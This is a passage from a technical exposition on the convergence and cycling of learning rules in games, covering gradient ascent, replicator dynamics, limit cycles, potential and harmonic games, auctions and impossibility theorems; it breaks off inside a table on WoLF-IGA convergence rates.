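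These results led Bowling to suggest that a good learning rule should either converge or earn more than every fixed strategy. A player whose strategy converges can't have negative regret in the long run, and in Shapley's game both players would have earned less if their strategies had converged. In a zero-sum game the two regrets add up to T times the duality gap, which is never negative, so the players can't both beat their best fixed strategies. Two rules that met Bowling's standard would therefore have to converge to an equilibrium in every zero-sum game.

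### Returning without repeating

GIGA doesn't meet that standard, because play in zero-sum games with more actions can keep moving forever, as it does in matching pennies. If the game has an interior equilibrium, one in which both players use all their actions, infinitesimal gradient ascent stays at a constant distance from it as long as every action keeps a positive probability. The path need not be a closed loop.

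Suppose each player picks a number from 1 to 3. The column player pays the row player 1 if both pick 1 or both pick 2, and c if both pick 3. Near the equilibrium, the motion splits into two independent rotations. One changes the balance between the first two actions and takes 2π units of time per turn. The other changes the weight on the third action and turns (1 + 2c)/3 times as fast. If c = 2, the path closes after three turns of the first rotation and five of the second. If c = √2, the ratio of the speeds is irrational, so the two rotations never return to their starting positions at the same moment, though they come arbitrarily close infinitely often.

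Mathematicians call this property *Poincaré recurrence*. In his work on the three-body problem, Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 that it holds in any system whose motion preserves volume and whose paths stay within a bounded region. A small patch of starting points keeps the same volume as it moves, so its images after 1, 2, 3 and more units of time all have equal volume. They all have to fit into a region of finite volume, so two of them must overlap. Running time backwards from that overlap shows that some later image overlaps the original patch. Some points of the patch therefore return to it, and a refinement of the argument shows that almost all of them do.

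Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved recurrence for a large family of learning rules in zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium. In continuous time, a player in this family adds up everything that each action would have earned so far, which gives the action's score. It then plays the strategy s that maximizes

(score of s) − h(s)

where the score of s is the average of the actions' scores, weighted by s, and h is a convex penalty that keeps the player from jumping to the action with the highest score. If h is half the sum of the squared probabilities, the rule is gradient ascent with running totals. The two players may use different penalties.

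Their proof checks Poincaré's two conditions for the differences between each player's scores, since adding the same amount to all the scores has no effect on the strategy. The rate at which a player's scores change depends only on what the opponent is playing, and not on the player's own scores. This is the same fact that put zeros on the diagonal of the matrix for IGA, and it means that the motion preserves volume. To show that the paths are bounded, the proof uses a quantity that generalizes H. While gradient ascent is inside the simplex, this quantity is half the squared distance from the equilibrium, apart from a constant. With v_r and v_c for the players' payoff vectors and starred strategies for the equilibrium, it changes at the rate

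v_r·(s − s*) + v_c·(w − w*)

In a zero-sum game, the terms v_r·s and v_c·w cancel. The other two also cancel, because an interior equilibrium strategy earns the value of the game against every opponent. The quantity is therefore constant, so the score differences stay bounded.

In Shapley's game, the motion of the scores also preserves volume, but no conserved quantity keeps the scores bounded. They can therefore grow without limit, and recurrence fails.

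If a zero-sum game has no interior equilibrium, the same quantity falls as the players give up the actions that no equilibrium uses. Play approaches the smallest face of the strategy space that contains all the equilibria, then keeps moving within it forever. The strategies are guaranteed to converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and it is pure. In continuous time, a player's total regret never exceeds a constant, whatever the opponent does, so low regret does not indicate whether the strategies converge.

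The recurrence theorem covers players who keep their running totals. If they instead project at every instant, as in IGA, each stretch along an edge can bring them closer to the equilibrium, and the theorem applies directly only to paths that stay in the interior. According to *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games*, recurrence also holds when the payoffs change periodically, but time averages may then not converge to the equilibrium, even if it stays fixed. For example, if the stakes in matching pennies rise and fall once per lap, the players move quickly through one part of the circle and slowly through another, so their average strategies shift away from ½.

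### Replicator dynamics

A different penalty, h = Σ s_i ln s_i, produces the replicator dynamics, which appeared earlier in coordination games:

ds_i/dt = s_i(v_i − Σ s_j v_j)

The sum is the player's average payoff. The version in discrete rounds, called multiplicative weights, multiplies each probability by e^(ηv_i) and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

With two actions, the equation becomes dα/dt = α(1 − α) times the IGA gradient, so each player moves in the same direction as under IGA but slows near the edges. In matching pennies, the product α(1 − α)β(1 − β) stays constant, so the paths are closed curves, nearly circular around the centre and nearly square near the edges.

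| | Gradient ascent with projection | Replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a poor action | takes a finite time | never complete |
| An action with probability zero | can return when it pays enough | stays at zero |
| Matching pennies | circles, after possible slides along an edge | closed curves that never touch the edge |
| Shapley's game | cycle with a constant period | each stop longer than the last |

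The last row follows from the first two. Under the replicator dynamics, an action that does badly for a long time becomes extremely rare, so it recovers slowly once it starts to do well. In Shapley's game, play therefore stays near each of the six outcomes for longer in every cycle. Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer showed that the time averages approach the same six-sided loop as under fictitious play. If a gradient learner projects in every round, the projection erases how far behind an abandoned action had fallen, so the cycles don't lengthen.

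### Chaotic play

In a two-action game the strategy pair moves in a plane, and paths of a smooth system in a plane can't cross, so they can do little besides converge or cycle. Czechowski and Piliouras extend this kind of analysis to networks in which each player has two actions and only one other player affects its payoffs. They give simple conditions under which the players' total payoff, averaged over time, is at least as good as at a Nash equilibrium. With three actions per player, the space is four-dimensional, and paths can wind around each other in more complicated ways.

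van Strien (2018), in *Hamiltonian flows with random-walk behavior originating from zero-sum games and fictitious play*, describes 3 × 3 zero-sum games in which the continuous version of fictitious play behaves like a random walk. After removing the steady approach to equilibrium, one can follow the direction from which play approaches. Some of these games have a repeating path surrounded by a series of ever smaller rings. Take any list of ring numbers in which each number differs from the one before by at most one. Some starting point leads to a path that crosses the rings in exactly that order. The rule contains no randomness, and the averages converge as Robinson's theorem requires, but a tiny change in the starting point can change the order in which players use their actions. In earlier work on a family of games that includes Shapley's, van Strien found that the players' choices can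 be chaotic as well.

Finite steps can cause chaos in even smaller games. According to Flokas and colleagues, Palaiopanos and colleagues proved that multiplicative weights can be chaotic in two-action potential games, where the players' incentives agree, and Cheung and Piliouras proved that it diverges chaotically from equilibrium in zero-sum games.

### Which cycles are stable

Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, give a test for predicting, without a simulation, which cycles learners end up in. The test applies to the replicator dynamics and to best-response dynamics, which is fictitious play in continuous time with the speed rescaled.

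The *preference graph* has a node for every combination of pure actions. An arrow leads from one node to another if a single player can move between them by switching its action without lowering its payoff. The arrow's weight is that player's gain. Under best-response dynamics, play can only move along these arrows, so a repeating pattern of play must follow a closed walk in the graph.

Between switches, both players play pure actions and the total payoff credited to each action grows at a constant rate, so the totals at one switch are a linear function of the totals at the previous one. Multiplying the matrices for all the switches in the cycle gives a single matrix that maps the totals at the start of a lap to those at its end. The cycle is stable if this matrix's largest eigenvalue is real and has only one eigenvector up to scaling, every other eigenvalue is smaller in absolute value,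 and totals that start along that eigenvector follow the cycle, spending some time at every action pair. The eigenvalue is then greater than 1, and each lap takes that many times as long as the one before. For Shapley's cycle, the eigenvalue is about 9.9.

The computation takes time polynomial in the size of the game and the length of the walk. Biggar and Papadimitriou also prove that a cycle is stable under one of the two rules exactly when it is stable under the other. As the scores grow, the replicator dynamics stay close to pure actions nearly all the time, and the difference between the two rules shrinks.

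If no arrow leads out of a cycle, the cycle attracts nearby play under the replicator dynamics whatever the sizes of the payoffs, so no computation is needed. Shapley's cycle has this property once both players' payoffs in the three empty cells are set slightly below zero, which removes the ties. This cycle is in the smallest two-player graph where a cycle of more than four outcomes has no arrow leading out. Jordan's game, with three players and two actions each, is the smallest such game with any number of players.

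In a cycle of four outcomes, such as the one in matching pennies, the matrix for a lap leaves the totals unchanged, so the laps don't lengthen. Play can follow the cycle forever, but infinitely many such paths lie side by side and none attracts the others, as with the circles of IGA. The time averages converge to a Nash equilibrium. Krishna and Sjöström proved that, in a two-player game with an interior equilibrium, the averages don't converge if continuous fictitious play follows a cycle of more than four outcomes. A two-action game has only four outcomes, so this failure can happen only in larger games.

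### A cycle as the outcome of the game

Biggar and Papadimitriou take up an earlier proposal by Papadimitriou and Piliouras that the meaning of a game lies in the stable outcomes of its dynamics, whether those are Nash equilibria or something else. This view fits Shapley's game well. Learning could come to rest only at the equilibrium, but almost no starting point leads there. The cycle attracts play under fictitious play and the replicator dynamics, and gradient learners move through the same six outcomes in the same order. Players also get higher payoffs on the cycle than at the equilibrium. Kleinberg and colleagues found that in some versions of Jordan's game, payoffs on the cycle can exceed the equilibrium payoff by an arbitrarily large factor. Biggar and Papadimitriou add that several laboratory experiments with human players have explored whether a cycle predicts behaviour better than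 the equilibrium.

A cycle is a less definite prediction than an equilibrium, though. When each lap takes longer than the last, the cycle gives the order of play but no long-run frequencies or average payoffs, although gradient learners that follow nearly the same route have both. The test can check a proposed cycle quickly, but it doesn't find one. A game can have a huge number of closed walks, and for some games none of them may be stable.

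At a Nash equilibrium, a player who works out the other's strategy has no reason to change their own. On Shapley's cycle, a player who noticed the pattern could win more often by switching actions earlier than the learning rule does, at least until the opponent adjusted. The cycle is therefore a good prediction for learners who keep following these rules, but not for players who can recognize the pattern.

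## Which classes of games converge

Whether gradient ascent converges depends largely on how the players' incentives are related. In a potential game, a single function gives every player's gain from changing its strategy. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018) point out in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* that gradient learners can't cycle in such a game. In a harmonic game, the gains cancel instead. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) describe in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* how continuous-time learning then stays at a fixed distance from equilibrium, under a suitable measure of distance. In strictly monotone games, a third class defined by Rosen in 1965, the payoffs curve enough that every path approaches a single equilibrium. The table shows how each class behaves under infinitesimal gradient ascent.

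| Class of game | Strategies | Time averages | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two actions each, not cyclic | converge to an equilibrium | same limit | Singh and colleagues |
| Dominance-solvable | reach the only equilibrium, if players keep running totals | same limit | proof below |
| Potential, including common-interest | climb the potential towards the set of equilibria | same limit, if the strategies have one | Mazumdar and colleagues |
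| Strictly monotone | converge to the only equilibrium | same limit | Rosen |
| Zero-sum matrix game with an interior equilibrium | circulate without converging | strategies approach equilibrium, payoffs approach the value | Mertikopoulos and colleagues; Zinkevich |
| Harmonic | circulate without converging | with two players, as in zero-sum games | Lazarsfeld and colleagues |
| Shapley's game, which is in none of these classes | spiral out to a cycle | strategies match the equilibrium, payoffs exceed it | Bowling |

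### Dominance-solvable games

A game is dominance-solvable if repeatedly deleting strictly dominated actions leaves each player with one action. Gradient ascent always reaches that outcome when each player starts with two actions. With more actions, the proof is simplest for players who keep running totals of their gradients and project them only to choose a strategy.

Suppose action j pays at least δ more than action i whatever the opponent does. The total for i then falls behind the total for j by at least δ per unit of time. Once the gap exceeds 1, the projection gives i zero probability, and that probability stays at zero because the gap keeps growing. From then on the players are effectively playing the smaller game, where the next dominated action starts to fall behind. After finitely many stages, only the equilibrium is left.

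The argument fails for players who project at every instant, because projection doesn't keep track of how far an action has fallen behind. Suppose action 3 always pays 0.1 less than action 2, and the player is playing only action 1 when a change in the opponent's play makes the three payoffs 0, 1 and 0.9. Action 3 now pays 0.27 more than the average of the three, so its probability rises at that rate, while the probability of action 2 rises at 0.37. A dominated action can return this way each time the player abandons a third action, which can't happen when the player has only two actions.

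### Potential games

Write Φ for the shared function of a potential game. Whenever one player changes its strategy, Φ changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. A player who follows its own gradient is therefore also climbing Φ, whether or not it knows that Φ exists, and

dΦ/dt = the sum of the players' squared speeds

The potential Φ rises along every path as long as either player's strategy is changing. A cycle is therefore impossible, because it would have to return Φ to an earlier value. By Lahkar and Sandholm's result, the points where neither strategy changes are exactly the Nash equilibria.

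In a common-interest game, Φ is the payoff that the players share. In other potential games, Φ may not track either player's payoff. A two-action game has a potential exactly when u = u', as in the prisoner's dilemma, where both are −1. Its potential is 0 if both players cooperate, 2 if one defects and 3 if both defect. Φ therefore rises when the players move from mutual cooperation to mutual defection, even though each player's payoff falls from 3 to 1.

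If u and u' have the same sign but differ in size, multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive number makes u and u' equal. This changes how fast that player's strategy moves but not its direction, so the potential of the rescaled game still rises along every path of the original game. Every two-action game with uu' > 0 is therefore a potential game, up to this rescaling.

The global maximum of the potential Φ is always an equilibrium, but some equilibria are not even local maxima. Mazumdar and colleagues give the example of two players who both want to lower the same function, for instance x²/2 + 2xy + y²/2. At (0, 0) neither player can lower the function alone, but if one moves to 1 and the other to −1, its value falls from 0 to −1. The equilibrium is therefore a saddle, like the mixed equilibrium of a coordination game. They prove that the set of starting points from which gradient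 learners converge to such a saddle has zero volume. Each player can have its own fixed step size, provided the steps are small compared with the curvature of the payoffs, but the theorem assumes a strategy space without edges. In a potential game, play that converges therefore almost always ends at a local maximum of Φ.

### Strictly monotone games and zero-sum games

Let g(s) be the list of all the players' gradients when their strategies are s. A game is strictly monotone if

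(g(s) − g(t))·(s − t) < 0

for every two different strategy profiles s and t. Now let t be an equilibrium s*. No player can gain by leaving s*, so g(s*)·(s − s*) is at most zero, and the inequality then makes g(s)·(s − s*) negative. Half the squared distance from s to s* changes at a rate of at most g(s)·(s − s*), because projection can only bring the players closer. So the distance falls along every path, and s* is the only equilibrium. Rosen's condition also lets one weight the players differently, in which case a weighted distance falls.

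In a simple case, two competing firms each choose a quantity, the price is 1 minus the total quantity, and production costs nothing. The first firm's gradient is 1 − 2q₁ − q₂, and the second's is 1 − 2q₂ − q₁. If two profiles differ by a in the first quantity and b in the second, the product in the definition is −(a² + b² + (a + b)²), which is always negative, so gradient ascent leads both firms to a quantity of 1/3 from any start.

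No matrix game is strictly monotone. If two profiles differ only in the row player's strategy, the row player's gradient is the same at both, because it doesn't depend on that player's own strategy. The product of the change in strategy and the change in gradient is therefore zero. Adding the −kx and −ky terms that turned the circles of matching pennies into inward spirals supplies the missing curvature and makes that game strictly monotone for any positive k.

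In a zero-sum matrix game, the product is zero for every pair of profiles because the row player's part and the column player's part cancel. The distance to an equilibrium therefore can't grow, but it need not shrink. This is why play circles in matching pennies and follows recurrent paths in larger games.

### Harmonic games

Conserved distances also occur outside zero-sum games, for example in harmonic games. A game is harmonic if each player's actions can be given positive weights so that, at every outcome, the weighted gains from all one-player deviations add up to zero. Each gain is multiplied by the weight of the action the player switches to.

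The earlier version of matching pennies, in which the row player receives two extra pennies when both coins show heads, is not zero-sum. It is harmonic, with weights of 2 for each of the row player's actions, 2 for the column player's heads and 4 for its tails:

| Outcome (row, column) | Row player's gain from switching × weight | Column player's gain from switching × weight | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
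| heads, heads | −4 × 2 = −8 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 0 |
| heads, tails | 2 × 2 = 4 | −2 × 2 = −4 | 0 |
| tails, heads | 4 × 2 = 8 | −2 × 4 = −8 | 0 |
| tails, tails | −2 × 2 = −4 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 0 |

The weights come from an equivalent condition, which Lazarsfeld and colleagues credit to Legacci and co-authors. A game is harmonic exactly when there are positive weights m_i for the players, and a profile s* that uses every action, such that

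Σ m_i [V_i(s) − V_i(s*_i, s_−i)] = 0 at every profile s

Here V_i(s*_i, s_−i) is player i's payoff if it switched to its strategy in s* while the others kept theirs in s. The profile s* is then a Nash equilibrium, and an action's weight is m_i times its probability in s*.

This form makes it easy to prove that every cyclic two-action game is harmonic. Let s* be the centre. If the row player moves from α to α*, it gives up its gradient times its displacement, which is uy·x. The column player gives up u'x·y. With weights |u'| for the row player and |u| for the column player, the sum is

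|u'|·uxy + |u|·u'xy = xy(u|u'| + u'|u|)

and the bracket is zero because u and u' have opposite signs. In the example, u = 6 and u' = −4, so the players' weights are 4 and 6. Splitting them in the equilibrium proportions, ½ to ½ and 1/3 to 2/3, gives the action weights in the table.

The same bracket appeared in dH/dt. In any harmonic game, the sum of m_i times player i's squared distance from s*_i is constant as long as play stays in the interior, because its rate of change is 2 Σ m_i g_i·(s_i − s*_i), which is zero. H is this sum for two players with two actions each.

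In a two-player harmonic game, the payoff matrices sum to zero once one matrix is rescaled and bonuses that depend only on the opponent's action are removed. Neither change affects the direction of a player's gradient. Two-player harmonic games are therefore equivalent to zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, and their averages converge for the same reasons. With three or more players, the payoffs need not have a constant sum even after rescaling, and the equilibria can form a set that isn't convex, so an average of equilibrium strategies may not be an equilibrium.

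As in the two-action case, finite steps upset the balance. For harmonic games whose payoffs are sums of two-player interactions, Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that when players track cumulative scores, their distance from an interior equilibrium grows by a factor of at least 1 + βη² per round, for some positive β. The theorem covers penalties that become infinitely steep at the edges, such as the one behind multiplicative weights. If players predict the next gradient, they drift toward the equilibrium instead.

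### Splitting a game into two parts

Candogan and co-authors showed in 2011 that every finite game is the sum of a potential game, a harmonic game with equal weights, and bonuses that affect no one's incentives. For two actions per player one can write the split down directly. Let p = (u + u')/2 and q = (u − u')/2. The harmonic part contributes

q(β − ½) to the row player's gradient and −q(α − ½) to the column player's

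which is matching pennies for some stake. The potential part contributes everything else, including p(β − ½) and p(α − ½). Since u = p + q and u' = p − q,

uu' = p² − q²

The sign that separates saddles from ellipses therefore depends on which kind of interaction is stronger. The centre is a saddle if the shared part p is larger in absolute value, and play follows ellipses around it if the opposed part q is larger.

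Even here, the split alone does not determine whether play converges, because the position of the centre also matters. If the row player in matching pennies receives a bonus b whenever it shows heads, the bonus adds only to the potential part and moves the centre to β* = ½ − b/4. With b = 1.9 the centre is still inside the square and the players cycle forever. Raising b to 2.1 hardly changes the size of either part, but it moves the centre outside the square and makes heads dominant, so play ends with the row player showing heads and the column player showing tails.

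In larger games the parts can combine into behaviour that neither has alone. Shapley's game is the average of two games. The first is rock-paper-scissors with the column player's actions renamed. In this game, gradient learners stay at a constant distance from equilibrium as long as every action is in use. The second is a common-interest game that pays both players 1 at the six outcomes of Shapley's cycle and 0 elsewhere. Here the learners climb to an equilibrium. In Shapley's game itself, nearly all play that starts near the equilibrium moves away from it and approaches a cycle.

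The mixture can also be uneven. *On the Geometry of Games and their Solvers* (Sun, Ma and Mguni, 2026) uses blends of rock-paper-scissors and a potential game as an example of games that fit no standard class. If the common-interest game above has a share λ and rock-paper-scissors a share 1 − λ, the blend has only one equilibrium for every λ between 0 and 1, and almost every displacement near it grows like e^(λt) as it rotates. Even a little common interest therefore turns the closed orbits of rock-paper-scissors into outward spirals, and learners still move away from the only equilibrium when the game is 99% common interest.

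Sun and colleagues also tested whether the decomposition helps in choosing a learning rule. They trained a network to combine six kinds of update, including plain gradient steps and fictitious play, using a short numerical description of each game. Results were significantly worse when the description came from the potential and harmonic parts than when the network learned its own. This finding depends on their choice of games and updates, but it agrees with the calculation above, which shows that the sizes of the two parts can't determine where play goes.

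### Pure equilibria attract and mixed ones do not

An equilibrium is strict if each player would do worse by changing strategy alone. Such an equilibrium is always pure, and gradient ascent reaches it from every nearby starting point in any kind of game.

This holds because there is a region around the equilibrium in which every alternative action still has a payoff at least δ lower than the equilibrium action. In this region, half the squared distance to the equilibrium falls at a rate of at least δ times the total probability that the players give to alternatives. This total is at least the distance divided by √2, so the distance shrinks by at least δ/√2 per unit of time. The players therefore can't leave the region, and they reach the equilibrium in finite time.

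In effectively all games, an equilibrium in which even one player mixes does not attract nearby play under any rule that combines scores with a convex penalty. These rules include gradient ascent with running totals and the replicator dynamics, and they have the best possible regret guarantees. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) reports this result, citing theorems by Flokas and co-authors (2020) and Giannou and co-authors (2021).

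This happens for the same reason that IGA has no attracting equilibrium inside the square. Near a mixed equilibrium, players stop using the actions that the equilibrium doesn't use, and the motion of their scores in the remaining smaller game preserves volume.

The two results explain much of the table. Gradient ascent can settle in coordination games because they have strict equilibria, which cyclic games lack. The results don't guarantee that play reaches a strict equilibrium when one exists, since play from some starting points may be drawn to a cycle elsewhere in the same game.

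### Payoffs with curvature

When strategies are quantities or network parameters, payoffs can curve, and mixed-looking interior equilibria can attract. Strict monotonicity asks for curvature in every direction, which is more than convergence needs. Suppose only the row player in matching pennies pays the penalty that previously applied to both:

dx/dt = 4y − kx, dy/dt = −4x

For k below 8, the eigenvalues have real part −k/2, so both players' strategies spiral inward at half the previous rate. The column player's payoff has no curvature in its own strategy, but the rotation keeps transferring that player's displacement to the row player, where the penalty reduces it.

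Wang and Chizat's *Local Convergence of Gradient Methods for Min-Max Games* gives a condition for convergence in smooth zero-sum games of any dimension. Without curvature, the motion near an equilibrium consists of rotations in separate planes. Gradient ascent converges from nearby starts if every such plane contains some direction with curvature. Two copies of matching pennies side by side, with a penalty in only one, fail this condition, and the copy without the penalty keeps circling. But for any fixed nonzero curvature, almost every choice of the interaction between the players satisfies the condition.

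When the curvature is weak but spread over many directions, the typical speed of convergence depends on the average curvature. In ordinary minimization it depends on the flattest direction, so the rotation helps here. Finite steps reduce this benefit because each one also adds the usual outward drift. In the example above, simultaneous updates converge only if η is below k/16. The theorem is local, so it doesn't cover paths that start far from the equilibrium.

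Curvature can also make learners converge to a point that isn't an equilibrium. Mazumdar and colleagues construct zero-sum games in which this happens. In one, the first player chooses x to lower x² + 2xy + y²/2 and the second chooses y to raise it. Play converges to (0, 0) from every start. Yet if x stays at 0, the second player's payoff is y²/2, so y = 0 is the worst choice. Play still returns to (0, 0) because the first player reacts to changes in y. When y becomes positive, x decreases, and the second player's gradient soon points back towards zero. This can't happen in a matrix game, since a payoff that is linear in a player's own strategy has no such local minimum.

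The relation between equilibria and attracting points therefore depends on the class of smooth game. For equilibria at which each player's own payoff curves strictly downward, Mazumdar and colleagues find:

| Smooth games | Is every attracting point an equilibrium? | Does every equilibrium attract? |
|---|---|---|
| General-sum | no | no |
| Two-player zero-sum | no | yes |
| Potential | yes | no |

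Other general-sum games have no attracting point. Mazumdar and colleagues note that a two-player game can have the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard model of a self-sustaining cycle, as its gradient dynamics, and that a three-player game can have the chaotic Lorenz system.

### Auctions

In a sealed-bid auction, a strategy is a function from the value a bidder places on the object to a bid. Simulated gradient learners find the equilibria of many auctions, and Bichler, Lunowa and colleagues, in *The Convergence of Learning Algorithms in Bayesian Auction Games*, looked for the reason. They first checked monotonicity, which fails in both first-price and second-price auctions. They then checked the weaker Minty condition, which requires only that the gradient never point away from the equilibrium:

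g(s)·(s − s*) ≤ 0 at every s

It holds in the second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid and bidding one's true value is best. It fails in the first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, even arbitrarily close to the equilibrium.

Bichler and colleagues prove convergence for a small case of the first-price auction, with two bidders whose values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Both bidders use the same bid function throughout. It has two straight pieces, with slope b₁ for values below ½ and slope b₂ for values above it. In equilibrium, each bidder bids half their value, so b₁ = b₂ = ½.

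Take b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0.1, so that bidders with low values bid everything and the bids then almost stop rising. The gradient is about 0.33 for b₁ and 0.27 for b₂. The first slope is moving away from ½ faster than the second is approaching it, and the ordinary distance to equilibrium grows. But the weighted distance

10(b₁ − ½)² + 26(b₂ − ½)²

falls here, and Bichler and colleagues prove that it falls from every other point as well, including points on the boundary. So gradient ascent converges, though some paths take a detour. The weights do the same job as in a harmonic game, except that this distance shrinks where H stays constant.

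For three and four pieces, they found functions with the same property numerically. In 100 runs from random starts for each number of pieces up to sixteen, gradient ascent moved consistently closer to equilibrium, though slowly in the larger cases. These results support convergence for bid functions with more pieces but don't prove it. They also don't show what happens when the two bidders learn separately, because sharing one function rules out cycles in which each bidder keeps adjusting to the other.

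### Why no simple rule works in every game

Since gradient ascent fails in so many games, one might look for a better rule that converges in all of them. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that a large class of rules can't do so, even if every game has only one equilibrium. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The rule is *uncoupled*. A player's movement may depend on its own payoff function and on everyone's current strategies, but not on the other players' payoff functions.
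- Movement is a deterministic and continuously differentiable function of the current strategies, with no other memory of the past.
- Convergence means that every path reaches the equilibrium, and that all eigenvalues there have negative real parts, so nearby displacements shrink exponentially.
- The rule has to work for a whole neighbourhood of games around a particular one.

Nothing requires the players to be sensible. The rule may lower a player's payoff, so the theorem covers far more than gradient ascent.

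One of their proofs uses Jordan's game, in which three players each choose between two actions. The first player wants to differ from the second, the second from the third, and the third from the first. At equilibrium, each player chooses each action with probability 0.5. If the third player earns 1.1 instead of 1 for one of its two ways of differing, the first player's equilibrium probability of one action must change from 0.5 to about 0.524 to keep the third player indifferent, while the other two players' probabilities stay at 0.5.

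The first player must stand still at (0.524, 0.5, 0.5) in the altered game, because that is the equilibrium. Under an uncoupled rule, the first player's motion can't depend on the third player's payoff, so the first player must also stand still at this point in the original game. The same holds for every value of the first player's probability near 0.5. Changing only that probability therefore leaves the first player's speed at zero, so the first diagonal entry of the matrix of effects is zero. The other two diagonal entries are zero for the same reason. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, so here they add up to zero and can't all have negative real parts.

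For IGA, the zeros on the diagonal came from payoffs that are linear in a player's own strategy. Hart and Mas-Colell's argument shows that any smooth uncoupled rule with equilibria as rest points has the same zeros. The argument also applies to matching pennies, since the column player's payoffs alone determine α*. In Jordan's game, gradient ascent moves away from the equilibrium instead of circling it, because two of its eigenvalues have real part 1 and displacements therefore grow like e^t.

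The argument fails if players know that the game is zero-sum, because a player's own payoffs then reveal the opponent's, and one can't alter one player's payoffs without altering the other's. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that some uncoupled rules do converge in all two-person zero-sum games, in two-person potential games and in dominance-solvable games. Uncoupled rules can also reach correlated equilibrium, which is weaker than Nash equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator recommends an action to each player and none gains by disobeying. Hart and Mas-Colell half-seriously propose a "Coordination Conservation Law", under which there must be coordination in either the equilibrium concept or the learning rule.

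Play can also reach an equilibrium if players experiment at random and remember earlier rounds. *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, a follow-up by Hart and Mas-Colell, shows that remembering the last two rounds is enough for play to reach a pure equilibrium with probability 1 in any game that has one. This process is closer to a search than to gradual improvement, and it doesn't help in matching pennies, which has no pure equilibrium.

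### When players may know everyone's payoffs

Some obstacles to convergence remain even without the uncoupled condition. Milionis and colleagues (2023) let the rule use all the payoffs and assume only that it is deterministic, continuous and memoryless, in continuous or discrete time. But they define convergence more strictly, requiring the chain recurrent points to be exactly the Nash equilibria. A point is chain recurrent if play that starts there can return to it with the help of arbitrarily small nudges along the way. IGA fails this test in matching pennies, where every point on every circle is chain recurrent.

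Their counterexample is a 3 × 3 variant of rock-paper-scissors due to Kohlberg and Mertens, whose equilibria form a closed loop with six sides. The space of strategy pairs has no holes, so no flow can continuously shrink it onto a loop, as would happen if all play flowed to the equilibria and stayed there. Some play must therefore remain away from the equilibria forever, whatever the rule.

This game depends on an exact coincidence among its payoffs, and almost all games have no such loop. Milionis and colleagues partly address this limitation by considering approximate equilibria, at which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. For payoffs between 0 and 1 and ε up to about 0.09, they find a family of games with positive volume in which no rule converges to the set of approximate equilibria. Convergence here, too, concerns the whole set, so a rule that reaches some approximate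 equilibria by leaving others does not count as converging.

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, show how much depends on that definition. The 2023 theorem requires a function that decreases along every path outside the equilibria and has the same value at equilibria that are connected to each other. Without the second requirement, the trivial rule of picking one equilibrium and moving straight towards it converges in every game from every start. In games without coincidences, this rule also meets the stricter definition if its speed falls to zero at the other equilibria.

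But players can follow this rule only if they have already found an equilibrium. No known algorithm finds one quickly in every game, and such an algorithm exists only if P = PPAD. PPAD is a class of search problems, and finding a Nash equilibrium is among the hardest of them. Most computer scientists expect P and PPAD to differ. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that if players could quickly compute each step of any rule that converges in all games, P would equal PPAD.

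The conjecture is stronger than the known hardness of finding equilibria, because a rule whose steps are easy to compute might still need exponentially many of them. Biggar and colleagues confirm that two families of convergent rules have steps that are hard to compute, under standard assumptions. They also prove that, unless PPAD equals the complexity class CLS, no convergent rule with easily computed steps has an easily computed measure of progress that always decreases. The general case is open, and they prove that a common style of argument, which treats the learning rule as a black box, is unlikely to settle it.

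## Changing the speed of learning

In a cyclic game, one player is always moving away from the centre while the other moves towards it, and under IGA the two movements balance exactly. If players move more slowly away from the centre than towards it, the circles become inward spirals. Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso used this idea in WoLF-IGA, where WoLF stands for "win or learn fast". Each player still follows its own gradient, but learns slowly while winning and quickly while losing.

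A player is *winning* if its current strategy earns more than its equilibrium strategy would earn against the same opponent. For the row player this means

V_r(α, β) > V_r(α*, β)

A winning player multiplies its gradient by l_min, and a player who isn't winning multiplies it by a larger number, l_max. If l_r and l_c are the multipliers that the row and column players are using at the moment, the strategies in a cyclic game follow

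dx/dt = l_r·uy, dy/dt = l_c·u'x

### Winning means moving away from the centre

The row player's payoff is linear in α, so the difference between playing α and playing α* is the displacement times the gradient:

V_r(α, β) − V_r(α*, β) = x·uy

The multiplier is positive, so dx/dt has the same sign as uy. The row player is therefore winning exactly when x and dx/dt have the same sign, that is, when α is moving away from α*. For the column player the difference is y·u'x. Since u and u' have opposite signs, exactly one player is winning at any moment, unless one of them is at its equilibrium strategy.

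A player could instead compare its payoff with what it earns at the equilibrium. The two tests agree in zero-sum games, but not in the tricky game. At (0.1, 0.9) the row player earns 1.02, which is less than its equilibrium payoff of 1.5 but more than the 0.70 it would earn against this opponent with α = ½. Bowling warns that a player using the simpler test would move quickly away from the equilibrium at such a point. That test never leads to convergence in the tricky game. The row player earns more than 1.5 whenever β is below ½, and the column player does whenever α is above ½, so each player always moves slowly in one direction and fast in the other. The path therefore shrinks in one quarter-turn, stretches by the same factor in another, and returns to its starting point.

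### How fast the spiral shrinks

Suppose u is positive and play starts at x = 0, y = y₀. During the first quarter-turn, the row player moves outward with multiplier l_min and the column player moves inward with l_max. While the multipliers stay fixed, |u'|l_max x² + |u|l_min y² is constant, by the same cancellation that conserved H. When y reaches zero, therefore,

|u'|x² = (l_min/l_max)·|u|y₀²

The left side is H at the end of the quarter-turn, and |u|y₀² is H at the start, so the quarter-turn multiplies the distance from the centre, measured by √H, by √(l_min/l_max). The players swap roles after each quarter-turn, and the distance shrinks by the same factor in the next one, so a full turn multiplies it by (l_min/l_max)².

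| l_max/l_min | Distance left after a quarter-turn | Distance left after a full turn | Turns to get 1,000 times closer |
|---|---|---|---|
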